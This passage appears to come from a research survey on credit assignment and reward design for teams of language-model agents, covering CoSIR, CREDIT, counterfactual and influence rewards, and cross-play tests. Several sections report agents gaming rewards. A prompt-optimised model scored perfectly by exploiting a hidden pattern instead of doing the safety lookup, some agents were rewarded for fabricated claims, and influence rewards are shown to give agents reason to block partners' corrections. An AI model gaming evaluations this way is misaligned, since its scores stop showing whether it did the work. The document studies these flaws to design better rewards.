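An agent loses reward for making up a rating, even if the rating happens to be true, because a statement earns credit only if the speaker saw the rating or heard it from a partner. The Among Us reward lacked this check. A truthful but unfavorable statement about the best option can mislead the team for a while, so the rules deduct only the reading penalty for it.

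A request adds no information by itself, so the trainer bases its reward on how much a hypothetical truthful reply would be worth to everyone except the agent giving it. The reward is capped at 2 bits and shrinks if the discussion may end before the replying agent speaks again. The asker earns it whether or not anyone replies, so an agent can learn to ask before its partners have learned to answer. An agent that leaves an answerable request waiting receives a separate penalty of 0.10. One drawback is that a sensible question earns nothing if the true answer is bad news about the best option.

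To check that agents use what they hear, the trainer asks each one for a private answer before its turn and again at the end. Each answer names a choice and gives a total for every option. After hearing about A's safety, agent 2 gets 0.81 for choosing A or 0.19 for choosing B. It can earn up to 1 more for reporting the correct totals, which are +1 for A and 0 for B because unknown ratings count as zero. If it ignored the message and left A's total at 0, it would lose half of this additional reward.

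However, this part of the reward treats partners' reports as true. An agent that receives a false rating earns the most by believing it, unless its own part of the table contradicts it. CoSIR therefore trains agents to absorb what their partners tell them, whereas the use rewards for debate also train them to judge whether it is correct.

### Transfer to other tasks

Chen and colleagues trained three small models, with one model playing every agent in a team. At each turn the model wrote 16 candidate messages, and the trainer scored all of them and picked one at random to continue the discussion. The trainer applied each reward to the relevant part of the message, so a useful rating and a pointless question in the same message were rewarded differently. Training took only three rounds of 60 games, or about 15 hours.

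They then tested the models on seven other tasks, which included HiddenBench, a quiz that split the evidence between documents, mathematics problems, and questions with pressure from peers. One comparison method, Theory of Mind, has each agent write down what its partners believe before it speaks. Another, TalkHier, adds a reviewer and a revision to every message. Outcome-RL trains on the same rating tables but rewards only the team's final result. These are the average scores over the seven tasks, in per cent:

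| Model | Untrained | Theory of Mind | TalkHier | Outcome-RL | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR raised every model's average score on every task, though many of the individual gains were no larger than the variation between repeated tests. The clearest gain was on HiddenBench, where CoSIR raised Qwen3-8B's score from 64.2% to 75.0%, while Outcome-RL raised it to 67.3%. The gains under peer pressure were smaller, between 0.6 and 3.3 points, which is consistent with a reward that never teaches agents to doubt a partner. Scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following changed by less than a point.

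The comparison with Outcome-RL is the closest thing to an ablation, a test that removes part of a method to see what it contributed. Outcome-RL replaces all three rewards at once, so the comparison cannot show whether sharing, requesting or using information mattered most. CoSIR also compares messages written at the same point in a discussion, while Outcome-RL assigns the final result to the whole discussion. Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed that finer comparisons can help a lot by themselves, so part of CoSIR's lead may come from them.

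After training, agents disclosed more of their private facts on HiddenBench. The share rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B, and from 9.9% to only 15.3% for Gemma. In conversations from three of the tasks, according to a judge model's ratings, agents ignored a partner's input in 22.8% of cases, down from 26.3%, and went ahead without a clarification they needed in 32.0%, down from 36.4%. By the same ratings, the share of conversations in which agents withheld information stayed at about 18.6%.

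Sharing evidence can help even when the speaker is wrong. In one discussion, four agents had to count how often a word appeared in lists they had divided among themselves. One agent said its list contained no occurrences, but also wrote out the list, which contained two. A partner noticed the mistake and corrected the total.

### When asking helps only the partner

CoSIR rewards an agent for asking a useful question. Under other rewards, an agent may have to give something up to obtain a fact that mostly benefits its partner. The agent may then make too little effort, which economists call moral hazard when others cannot easily see who made the effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) introduces a game for studying this problem.

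Each of two agents must choose one of four options. Each option has a visible value, but one is secretly unsafe, and only the partner can find out which. First, each agent either answers its own easy question for 0.35 points or gives up 0.10 points to look up its partner's unsafe option. An agent that looked it up can then post a warning. Both agents then choose, and the correct choice is the most valuable safe option. An agent gets 0.15 points for choosing correctly and another 0.50 if its partner does too.

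For example, an agent might have options worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, where the one worth 13 is unsafe. The agent should choose the option worth 8, but without a warning the unsafe one looks better.

If agents choose correctly only after a warning, an agent's own payoff is:

| | Partner looks up the fact | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the fact | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

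Both agents do best if both look up the facts, but an agent that does so alone is worse off for it. An agent gains from looking up the facts only if its partner is more than 90% likely to do the same. If the penalty for a lookup rises from 0.10 to 0.20, each agent gains by leaving the lookup to its partner, although both would still be better off if both did it than if neither did.

Models failed at different steps. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the facts every time and always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 77.8% of games and Muse Spark 1.1 in 22.2%. OLMo-7B looked up the fact 76.9% of the time, but this led to a correct warning and the right choice by its partner only 11.2% of the time, so counting lookups alone would have made it seem a better partner than it was.

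Malenfant also varied the share of the team reward that went to the agent looking up the fact, with a scripted partner that always cooperated. When a lookup deducts 0.10 from that agent's payoff, the agent gains from it only if it receives at least 45% of the team reward. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this threshold closely. Claude Fable 5 looked up the fact in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. So a model that follows its own reward more closely can be a worse partner when that reward leaves out the benefit to others.

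Training a model's weights could also teach one step without the others. Training Qwen3-0.6B to imitate scripted examples raised its lookups from 0.4% to 74.5%, but the partner used a correct warning in only 6.0% of opportunities. The same training raised SmolLM3-3B's team success from 0.9% to 64.7%.

### Succeeding without the lookup

Malenfant then improved the models' prompts with GEPA, a method in which a model rewrites its own instructions after reviewing its attempts and their scores. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its lookups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

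This was possible because the most valuable option in the game was always the unsafe one. Muse Spark's new prompts instructed it to pick the second most valuable. Two agents that do this and also answer their own questions score 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 for agents that look up the facts and warn each other. The shortcut was the better strategy in that game because the pattern revealed the hidden fact.

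The shortcut failed when Malenfant changed the pattern. With the same prompts, Muse Spark succeeded in 12.5% of games when value and safety were unrelated, and in none when the least valuable option was the unsafe one. Without those prompts, it scored 89.1% and 100% in these two versions. GEPA also produced three prompts for Claude Opus 4.8. With one, Claude always looked up the facts and scored 100% in both new versions, while with the other two it used the shortcut and failed as Muse Spark had with its new prompts. All three prompts scored 100% in the original game, so the team's success rate there did not show which ones led to the shortcut.

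Malenfant designed a second method, CREDIT, to favour prompts that lead agents to complete all three steps. CREDIT changes only the prompts, not the model's weights. It also uses GEPA to propose new wording, but it scores the proposals differently.

For each training game, CREDIT creates four versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options. No fixed rule based on the visible values can solve all four. It then replays each version with and without the lookup:

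value of the lookup = team score with the lookup − best team score without it.

Because the replay continues to the end of the game, the score depends on whether the agent passed the fact on and whether its partner used it. The agent earns credit only if, in every version, it looked up the fact and the lookup improved the score. The credit is the smallest of these improvements.

This can be too strict. If both agents look up the facts and choose correctly, the team scores 0.55. If one agent answers its own question instead, the team scores 0.20 in the version where the partner guesses wrong and 0.775 in the version where it guesses right. The lookup is therefore worth 0.35 in the first version and −0.225 in the second, so the agent gets no credit for it.

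Besides using that number, CREDIT improves the prompts in stages. It starts with the lookup prompt, while the program supplies correct warnings and a partner that responds to them. It then improves the warning prompt after a forced lookup, the choice prompt after a correct warning, and finally all three together. This staged training may explain much of the result. All three optimised prompts for Claude Opus 4.8 had zero credit in the final check during training, yet they completed every step in the tests.

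The table shows Muse Spark's team success, in per cent:

| Prompts | Most valuable option unsafe | No pattern | Least valuable option unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2 | 89.1 | 100 |
| GEPA | 100 | 12.5 | 0 |
| CREDIT | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Smaller models improved less. In the original game, OLMo-7B with CREDIT looked up 99.0% of the facts, but its teams succeeded only 42.2% of the time, because agents still failed to pass on or use many of those facts.

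Muse Spark also kept looking up facts it didn't need. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, an agent could usually choose correctly without a warning, but Muse Spark still looked up the fact every time. Only 7.3% of these lookups gave a better score than skipping them. CREDIT had made the model a reliable partner but had not taught it to judge when a lookup was worthwhile.

### Knowing who holds which fact

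Both CoSIR and CREDIT need a record of who holds which fact and what the right answer is. CoSIR uses that record to check whether a statement is true and whether a partner could have answered a question. CREDIT also has to change a hidden fact and run the game again. Ordinary work rarely provides such a record or a way to rerun the task with one fact changed. When several agents repair a program, for example, their logs can record who opened which file but not which line a partner needed to know about, and often nobody knows that a fact matters until the repair fails.

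Designers can build more realistic tasks around a known record. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents that must ask a person for facts missing from a request. A program computes exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. But someone still has to specify all the facts and turn the decision into a problem the program can solve.

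Replacing the exact calculation with a language model loosens this requirement. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a clarifying question by how much the reply increases the probability that a frozen model gives to the correct answer:

reward = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

This score requires the correct answer but no table of facts, and the replies come from a simulated user that knows what the request means. Using the same score for messages between agents would be riskier, because a made-up claim can also raise the model's probability for the correct answer, as it did with the crewmates in Among Us.

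## Measuring how much a partner's contribution mattered

Running the team again without a message tests whether the message changed the result. This is more direct than measuring a model's confidence in the right answer, which a message can raise without changing what the team does. A counterfactual reward is the team's result minus an estimate of the result without a given agent or message. CREDIT applied this test to a single lookup in a small game, and several methods from 2026 apply it to mathematics, science questions and programming.

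### Difference rewards and COMA

The idea is older than language models. In 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied how to reward the members of a group so that each one learns to serve the whole. Their difference reward for agent *i* is

D_i = R(a_i, a_others) − R(default, a_others),

where a_i is what the agent did, a_others is what its partners did, and the default is a fixed action such as doing nothing.

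Because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent *i* did, anything the agent does to raise its own reward also raises the team's. This is not true of a bonus for an adviser whose answer the solver adopts. The subtraction also removes some of the random variation in the reward that comes from partners' actions. Wolpert and Tumer had a second version that replaces the default with the average result if the agent had acted as it usually does. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends this version to language models.

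*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced a deep-learning method called COMA that works in a similar way. During training, a central network called a critic sees what every agent does and learns to predict the total reward Q. Agent *i* gets the advantage

A_i = Q(a_i, a_others) − Σ π_i(a′)·Q(a′, a_others),

where the sum runs over every action a′ the agent could have taken, weighted by how often it takes it. Suppose an agent attacks 75% of the time, and the critic predicts a reward of 8 for attacking and 4 for retreating. The baseline is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, so attacking gets +1 and retreating gets −3. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, this baseline does not bias training, because it is the same whatever the agent did. In battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA learned faster and ended up better than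 other multi-agent methods with critics.

Neither method carries over directly to language models. COMA's sum covers a handful of moves in a game, but nobody can list every message an adviser might write. Difference rewards hold the partners' actions fixed, which suits agents that act at the same moment, but an adviser speaks before the solver answers. If the solver's final answer stays fixed when the advice is removed, the result doesn't change and all advice gets zero credit. To measure a message's value, the trainer has to let everyone who read it act again.

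### What the adviser earns

In the running example, a solver working alone is right on 60 of 100 tasks and the adviser on 70. Without the adviser, the solver would keep its first answer. The adviser's counterfactual reward is therefore the final result (1 or 0) minus the result of the solver's first answer:

| First answers | Tasks | Shared reward, solver always accepts | Adviser's credit, solver always accepts | Adviser's credit, solver has perfect judgement |
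|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the adviser right | 28 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Only the solver right | 18 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The same adviser, giving the same advice, earns almost three times as much with a better solver. With *a* as the share of right corrections the solver accepts and *k* as the share of its own right answers it keeps, the adviser's average credit is

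0.28*a* − 0.18(1 − *k*).

This measure can be negative. An adviser that is right 70% of the time would score −0.05 when paired with the 70-billion-parameter model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained only to resist persuasion. The score fairly reflects what the adviser adds to this team, but it is a poor guide to the quality of its advice.

The average is not what trains the adviser, however. Training responds to the difference in reward between right and wrong advice, which in this example is

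0.4*a* + 0.6(1 − *k*).

The adviser's incentive to be right is 0.4 with a solver of perfect judgement and 1.0 with one that always accepts the advice. The incentive is stronger in the second case because wrong advice always leads to a wrong result. As the solver improves during joint training, the adviser therefore gets a weaker learning signal.

Removing one agent at a time also undervalues agents that can replace each other. On the 42 tasks where both are right, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. With perfect judgement, the adviser's average credit is 0.28 and the solver's is 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18, which add up to much less than the team's 0.88. The Shapley value, from game theory, fixes this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. The adviser adds 0.70 if it comes first and 0.28 if it comes second, so its Shapley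 value is 0.49. The solver's is 0.39, and the two add up to 0.88. The drawback is that the number of subsets to test doubles with each additional agent. A team of ten has 1,023 non-empty subsets.

### Removing the adviser

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply the idea to a thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, works as follows:

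1. The pair attempts each problem four times.
2. The solver also answers the problem four times alone.
3. The thinker's credit for each joint attempt is the joint result minus the result of one solo attempt.
4. The trainer squeezes the credits into a limited range and turns them into advantages as in GRPO.

Removing the solver would leave no answer to score, so the solver's reward is a mixture of the joint and solo results. The joint result counts for half when the thinker has made no difference on average, and for more when it has helped. Part of the solver's reward therefore depends on how well it works alone rather than on how it uses the thinker's reasoning.

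Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result does not bias training and can reduce noise compared with subtracting nothing. But GRPO already subtracts the group's mean, and subtracting the solo results as well can make training worse than subtracting the mean alone. Suppose all four joint attempts score 1, and the solo attempts score 1, 0, 1 and 0. The credits are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which GRPO converts to advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1. Training favours the second and fourth pieces of reasoning only because unrelated solo attempts failed. An ordinary shared reward would give all four an advantage of zero.

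These accidents cancel out over many groups, and averaging the four solo results would remove them. But the average is the same for every attempt at the problem, so subtracting the group's mean would remove that average too. For an agent that acts first, comparing several attempts at the same problem already does most of what the counterfactual is meant to do.

The results fit this view. Under GRPO, CCPO scored higher than a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five mathematics tests. On the 500 problems in MATH500, it scored higher with all four models, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. On a smaller test, AMC23, it raised one model's score from 42.5% to 52.5% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45.0%. With a different optimiser, GSPO, CCPO scored higher in seven comparisons, lower in five and the same in three. Each figure comes from one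 training run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward.

Removing the thinker after training was more informative. It lowered the solver's MATH500 score by 4.6 points for the smallest model and by 1.4 and 1.6 points for two larger ones. The solvers used what the thinker wrote, although it made little difference to the larger models.

The same paper also tests SEPO, a method that needs no extra attempts. The thinker and solver rate their own and each other's contributions, and the ratings set each agent's share of the credit when the answer is right and of the blame when it is wrong. The ratings adjust a reward of +1 or −1 by at most about 0.2. An agent that always exaggerates its own importance therefore gets a higher reward when the answer is right but a lower one when it is wrong. SEPO did about as well as CCPO.

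### Replacing one message

Instead of removing the adviser, a trainer can compare its message with others it might have written. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Trace Is the State* with a method called C3. The trainer goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team run to the end after each one. A message's advantage is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives.

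Suppose an adviser writes two messages about one problem, and the solver answers four times after each:

| Message | Solver's results | Advantage of the message | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

C3 compares each of the solver's answers only with others that followed the same message. A right answer after bad advice therefore gets the most credit, and a wrong answer after good advice gets the largest penalty. A shared reward would give every right answer +0.50 and every wrong one −0.50. C3 reinforces correct use of advice without a separate bonus or a judgment about whether the solver accepted or rejected the advice.

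This arrangement also requires fewer messages than eight separate attempts. The eight solver answers double as the test of the two messages, so the team writes 10 messages in all instead of 16.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting credit exact, meaning that it has no systematic error. It can still be very noisy. If *n* alternatives share *B* continuations, the variance of each advantage is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1)),

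where σ² is the variance of the final result after a given message. With two messages, eight continuations and a success rate near 50%, the standard deviation is about 0.35. The advantages of ±0.50 in the table could easily be chance.

To test the credit estimates, the researchers had an adviser write four messages for each problem and ranked them by their results over four continuations. This ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with a second one based on 16 new continuations, close to the 0.73 between two rankings that each used 16. A critic trained to predict the results from the text, as in COMA, reached only 0.29, and a gap remained even with four times as much training data. For language models, running continuations from alternative messages seems much more reliable than predicting their results.

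The rankings were less reliable in longer chains. The researchers split the continuations for the first agent's messages into two halves and ranked the messages using each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The correlation fell mostly because the first agent's messages mattered less in longer chains. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restated the problem, and how it did so hardly affected the answer nine steps later. More continuations would reduce the noise, but the first agent would still have little to learn from the rankings.

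The method also requires the trainer to restore everything that could affect the rest of the run. In the mathematics experiments, the agents read only the problem and earlier messages, so restoring the text was enough. For agents that edit files, query a changing website or keep a private memory, the trainer must restore much more. If something relevant is missing, the replay may lead the trainer to credit the wrong message.

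C3 had a large advantage when Chen and colleagues used it for training. Over five training runs, a two-agent team limited to 512 tokens per message averaged 82.8% on MATH500 with C3, compared with 74.5% with MAGRPO, which gives both agents the same credit, and 69.3% with a method that uses a critic. The short limit probably explains much of the gap. With 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%, and C3 raised this only to 89.5%. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before that run broke down and its score fell to 1.9%. C3's way of assigning credit seems to have helped the agents finish within a tight limit, and perhaps train stably, more than it helped them solve harder problems.

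### Estimating credit from the team's own attempts

COSAC, the method that Deshmukh and colleagues propose, avoids scoring any replays. It is for teams that act in a fixed order. The trainer collects a batch of attempts and fits a simple formula for the team's reward,

R ≈ φ₁(a₁) + φ₂(a₂) + … + φ_K(a_K),

in which each agent's action adds its own number of points. An agent's credit then has a direct part, from its own term, and an indirect part, from its effect on what later agents do. To estimate the indirect part, the trainer has the later agents continue from different actions and looks up the points for what they do, without scoring the new results.

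Suppose two agents answer a multiple-choice question in turn, and the first chooses B or C equally often. In the fitted formula, the first agent's choice adds 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, and the second agent's adds 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. The second agent chooses B 80% of the time after seeing B and 30% after seeing C. The first agent's credit for choosing B is:

- Direct: 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, where 0.15 is its average over both choices.
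- Indirect: 0.52 − 0.42 = 0.10, where 0.52 is the second agent's expected points after B and 0.42 is the average over both choices.

Two thirds of the credit comes from leading a partner to the better answer.

The formula fails when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. In a test game, two agents scored only if their choices matched in a certain way, so no choice was good or bad by itself. Agents trained with COSAC learned this game more slowly than agents trained with a shared reward, with an average shortfall of 0.144 compared with 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of choices reduced COSAC's shortfall to 0.084, but the number of such terms grows quickly with the number of agents and choices.

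Deshmukh and colleagues tried COSAC with four small language models that answered science questions in turn, each reading the earlier answers. In one version, the reward was for correct consensus, meaning agreement on the right answer. This gives an agent a reason to follow a partner that is right, without rewarding agreement on a wrong answer. Another version rewarded individual correctness. The table shows the average reward over the whole of training and at the end:

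| Reward | Shared credit, average | COSAC, average | Shared credit, end | COSAC, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Individual correctness | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

Separate credit helped more when the agents had to agree, as one would expect. But the test covered only ten questions, and the researchers chose them because the agents initially disagreed on them. The scores also come from training on those same questions.

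In a second test, a planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short programs. COSAC reduced the average shortfall during training by 61%, but 81% of that improvement came from a single task. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. In 22 of 30 pairs of runs, COSAC and shared credit ended with the same score. The main benefit was faster learning, but COSAC also used a higher learning rate to compensate for its smaller advantage values.

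For free text like this, the trainer first has to group messages by similarity, and every message in a group gets the same points. A correct review and a plausible but mistaken one may use nearly the same words, so this method is a poor way to detect correct use of a partner's work.

How much COSAC saves depends on which steps take the most time or compute. The programming test used 12 attempts per update, four agents and four continuations for each agent, so scoring every continuation would have required 192 more runs of the unit tests per update. That would matter if scoring required a large model or a robot, but unit tests usually take little compute, and COSAC still has to generate the continuations.

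On the science questions, C3 did worse than shared credit, with an average reward of 0.564 for correct consensus. This does not necessarily contradict its success in mathematics, because the two papers account for replays differently. Chen and colleagues also use the solver's answers to test the adviser's messages. Deshmukh and colleagues count C3's replays as extra reward evaluations, so C3 received fewer updates in their matched comparisons. Sharing replays is easy with two agents but harder with four, where testing just two alternatives at every step would produce 16 endings.

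### Influence and correct use

Counterfactual rewards measure whether a message improved the result, while influence rewards measure whether it changed what a partner did. Influence is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But an adviser rewarded for influence would do better with a gullible solver than with one that has perfect judgement. In the running example, a solver that always accepts advice changes its answer in 58 tasks, and one with perfect judgement does so in only 28.

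Natasha Jaques and colleagues made influence a popular reward in 2019 with *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For an adviser's message, their measure would be

influence = Σ p(y | message) · log₂[p(y | message) / p(y)],

where *y* is a possible answer from the solver and p(y) is its average probability over the messages the adviser might have sent. If a confident message raises the probability that the solver answers "12" from 0.2 to 0.9, its influence is about 1.65 bits. Whether 12 is the right answer does not enter the formula.

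Influence is more useful for finding agents that do nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents, which leave the reasoning to their partners, and traces the problem to how GRPO's training formula handles attempts with several turns. Its method gives more credit to agents whose work affects what follows, using an influence measure inspired by the Shapley value. It also adds a reward, which a program can check, for discarding a bad partial result and restarting. The method reduced laziness and did better than strong single-agent and multi-agent alternatives on several reasoning tests.

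The restart reward covers a case that a reward for influence does not. A bad plan has a lot of influence if the next agent follows it, but may have very little if that agent correctly throws it away. An agent rewarded only for influence would therefore have a reason to stop its partners from restarting.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, deal with harmful influence in games by adding a gate. They give the example of two hunters chasing prey. One hunter can influence the other by making way for it, which helps only several steps later, or by blocking its route, which has a large effect but lets the prey escape. Their reward is

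bonus = λ × gate × effect.

A learned model of the game predicts where the teammates will be over the next few steps, both after the agent's real action and after up to 64 alternative actions. The effect is the average difference between these predictions. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage, so the agent gets little reward for influence when the team does worse than expected.

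On three StarCraft maps, the full method won 88.8% of battles, compared with 84.4% without the gate and 75.6% for the underlying method with no influence reward. Rewarding influence therefore helped even without the gate, probably because the agents also received the ordinary reward for winning. With the gate but predicting only one step ahead, the method won 82.5%. Predicting further ahead helped only up to a point. The win rate was 74.7% at eight steps and 68.2% at ten, both lower than with no influence reward, because the model's predictions no longer distinguished large effects from small ones.

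The gate depends on how the whole team performs, so even with the gate, the bonus does not measure correct use. An agent that misleads one partner still gets a bonus if the others make up for it. When the team does badly, the gate withholds the bonus but does not penalise the agent that caused the problem. These errors should be fairly rare in a team of two, where there are few other explanations for the result, and should become more common as the team grows.

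### Shared credit did better on radiology reports

*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) compared a counterfactual reward with a shared one in a realistic task. Three agents described the left, right and central parts of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combined their descriptions into a report. In the counterfactual version, the fourth agent wrote the report again without one of the descriptions, and the agent responsible for that description received the difference between the two reports' scores as its reward. The fourth agent kept the shared reward.

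The comparison used three measures of clinical accuracy on two collections of X-rays:

| Measure | Shared, first collection | Counterfactual, first collection | Shared, second collection | Counterfactual, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.316 | 0.292 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.556 | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.478 |
| GREEN | 0.398 | 0.369 | 0.659 | 0.614 |

The counterfactual version did worse than the shared reward on all six and, on most of them, slightly worse than a single agent trained without partners.

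This is stronger evidence against counterfactual rewards than CCPO's mixed results, because the subtraction could have helped more here. The three descriptions vary independently between attempts, and the rewritten report keeps the other two. The difference should therefore remove some of the luck due to partners, which a group mean cannot do.

Baba and colleagues suggest that the fourth agent had never learned to write a report with a description missing. If so, the difference measures both how useful the description was and how well the agent copes with an unfamiliar input. They could have tested this explanation by occasionally leaving out a description during training, but did not. Rewriting the report also adds random variation. The fixed division of work may matter too, because each agent had its own part of the image and there was little chance that any of them would be useless.

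### Help that the partner never sees

Sometimes an agent benefits from a partner's action without knowing about it. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a small grid world to study this. Two agents each have a locked door, but they share one key. An agent gets 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both get another 1 point if both doors open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it, but the second can't tell whether its partner left the key there.

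The researchers tested nine learning methods, including COMA. Agents trained with any of the nine opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With COMA, the agents almost stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Telling them what they had just done helped only with the simplest method, which trained each agent separately and without COMA's counterfactual baseline. Those agents learned to share the key, although their success varied a lot until the researchers added a correction to the training formula.

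A counterfactual baseline does not solve this problem because it depends on the partner's current behaviour. Dropping the key achieves nothing until the partner has learned to find it and open the door, and the partner cannot practise until somebody drops it. An accurate counterfactual reward would therefore be zero the first few times the key is dropped. An adviser could likewise earn nothing if its solver has not yet learned to read advice. Demonstrations, or a bonus that fades during training, would be more useful at that stage.

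The agents in the grid world had limited memories and saw only nearby squares, but language-model agents normally have a record of their own earlier actions, and the trainer has a record of every agent's actions. The grid-world results are therefore more useful as a warning about early training than as a prediction for language models.

### When separate credit is worth its cost

Replaying a message saves the most data for agents that act late. Suppose earlier work leaves a team with a 90% chance of success half the time and a 10% chance the other half. The variance of the result is 0.25 across all attempts, but only 0.09 among attempts that start from the same earlier work. Detecting a 5-point contribution from the last agent would then take about 290 attempts with the contribution and 290 without it, instead of 800 of each. Those attempts are also short, because only the last agent has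 to act again. The first agent has no earlier work to hold fixed, and testing its message requires running every agent after it.

Team size matters too. In simple choice games with no language models, Deshmukh and colleagues found that shared credit learned slightly faster than COSAC with two agents, about as fast with four, and more slowly with six or more. With ten agents, the average shortfall was 0.125 for shared credit and 0.102 for COSAC. For a solver and an adviser, a shared reward and several attempts from the same starting point are probably enough, unless replays take as little compute as they did for C3.

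Replays are hard to justify for a large organisation of agents that works for hours, because the trainer would have to restore every file and conversation, then run hours of further work to learn about one message. Avalon-M1 did well without dividing the credit. Separate credit would make more sense for short pieces of that work, such as a review followed by a repair, where a test can score the outcome within minutes.

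Developers can also measure contributions without training on them. Rerunning a few hundred finished tasks with one agent removed takes far less compute than doing so at every training update, and noisy estimates for individual tasks are acceptable when only the average matters. Such a test could show whether Avalon-M1's extra specialists were helping. It should include both tasks where the agent's message was wrong and tasks where it was right, because a partner that ignores every message looks the same as one that rejects only bad messages until the message is right.

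## Whether trained agents can work with new or faulty partners

Removing an agent or replaying its messages shows what it adds to the team it trained with, but not how well it would work in another team. Developers replace one model and keep the rest, or connect their agents to another company's, so a trained agent may have to work with unfamiliar partners. Some of these partners will make mistakes that its training partners never made.

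### How a team develops private conventions

Suppose a programmer and a reviewer train together, and the reviewer sometimes sends no message. Silence could mean that the reviewer approves the code or is still checking it. Either meaning works if both agents use the same one.

Neither agent has a settled habit at the start. If the programmer happens to treat silence as approval slightly more often, the reviewer earns slightly more by staying silent when it approves. The programmer then earns more by reading silence that way. This small initial tendency grows until both agents always follow the same convention.

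Both meanings earn the same reward, so each training run settles on one at random. Every team scores 100% when its own members work together. A programmer from one team and a reviewer from another share a convention half the time, so if a mismatch always causes failure, such pairs average 50%. If the task depends on three independent conventions of this kind, the average falls to 12.5%.

Cross-play is a test that pairs agents from separate training runs, which have never met. For runs *i* and *j* and a task with two roles, the cross-play score is

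½ [J(first role from *i*, second role from *j*) + J(first role from *j*, second role from *i*)],

where J is the expected reward. The self-play score takes both agents from the same run. The gap between the two scores measures how much of a team's skill depends on familiar partners.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting agents to do well in cross-play the first time they meet. Their developers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on how to play a particular game. Ad hoc teamwork is a broader problem, in which an agent joins partners that weren't trained to work with it and may learn about them as they work together.

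### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated the problem with a simple game. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A team that trains together settles on one of the nine, but players from different teams match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. Players who haven't trained together should choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

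Their method, other-play, leads agents to that choice by shuffling the labels of interchangeable items during training. One agent's "lever 3" may be its partner's "lever 7", so an agent that always chooses lever 3 is not reliably rewarded.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Agents from one strong self-play method scored about 24 out of 25 with their own partners and about 2.5 in cross-play. Other-play, which shuffles the card colours separately for each agent, raised the cross-play score to about 15. In a small test with 20 people, an other-play agent averaged about 16 points and a self-play agent about 9.

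Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) had already found a similar problem with human partners in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. Agents trained by self-play did well together but much worse with people, who played differently from the agents' training partners. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained a new agent with that model as a frozen partner. In tests with 60 people across five kitchens, this agent was a better partner overall than the self-play agent.

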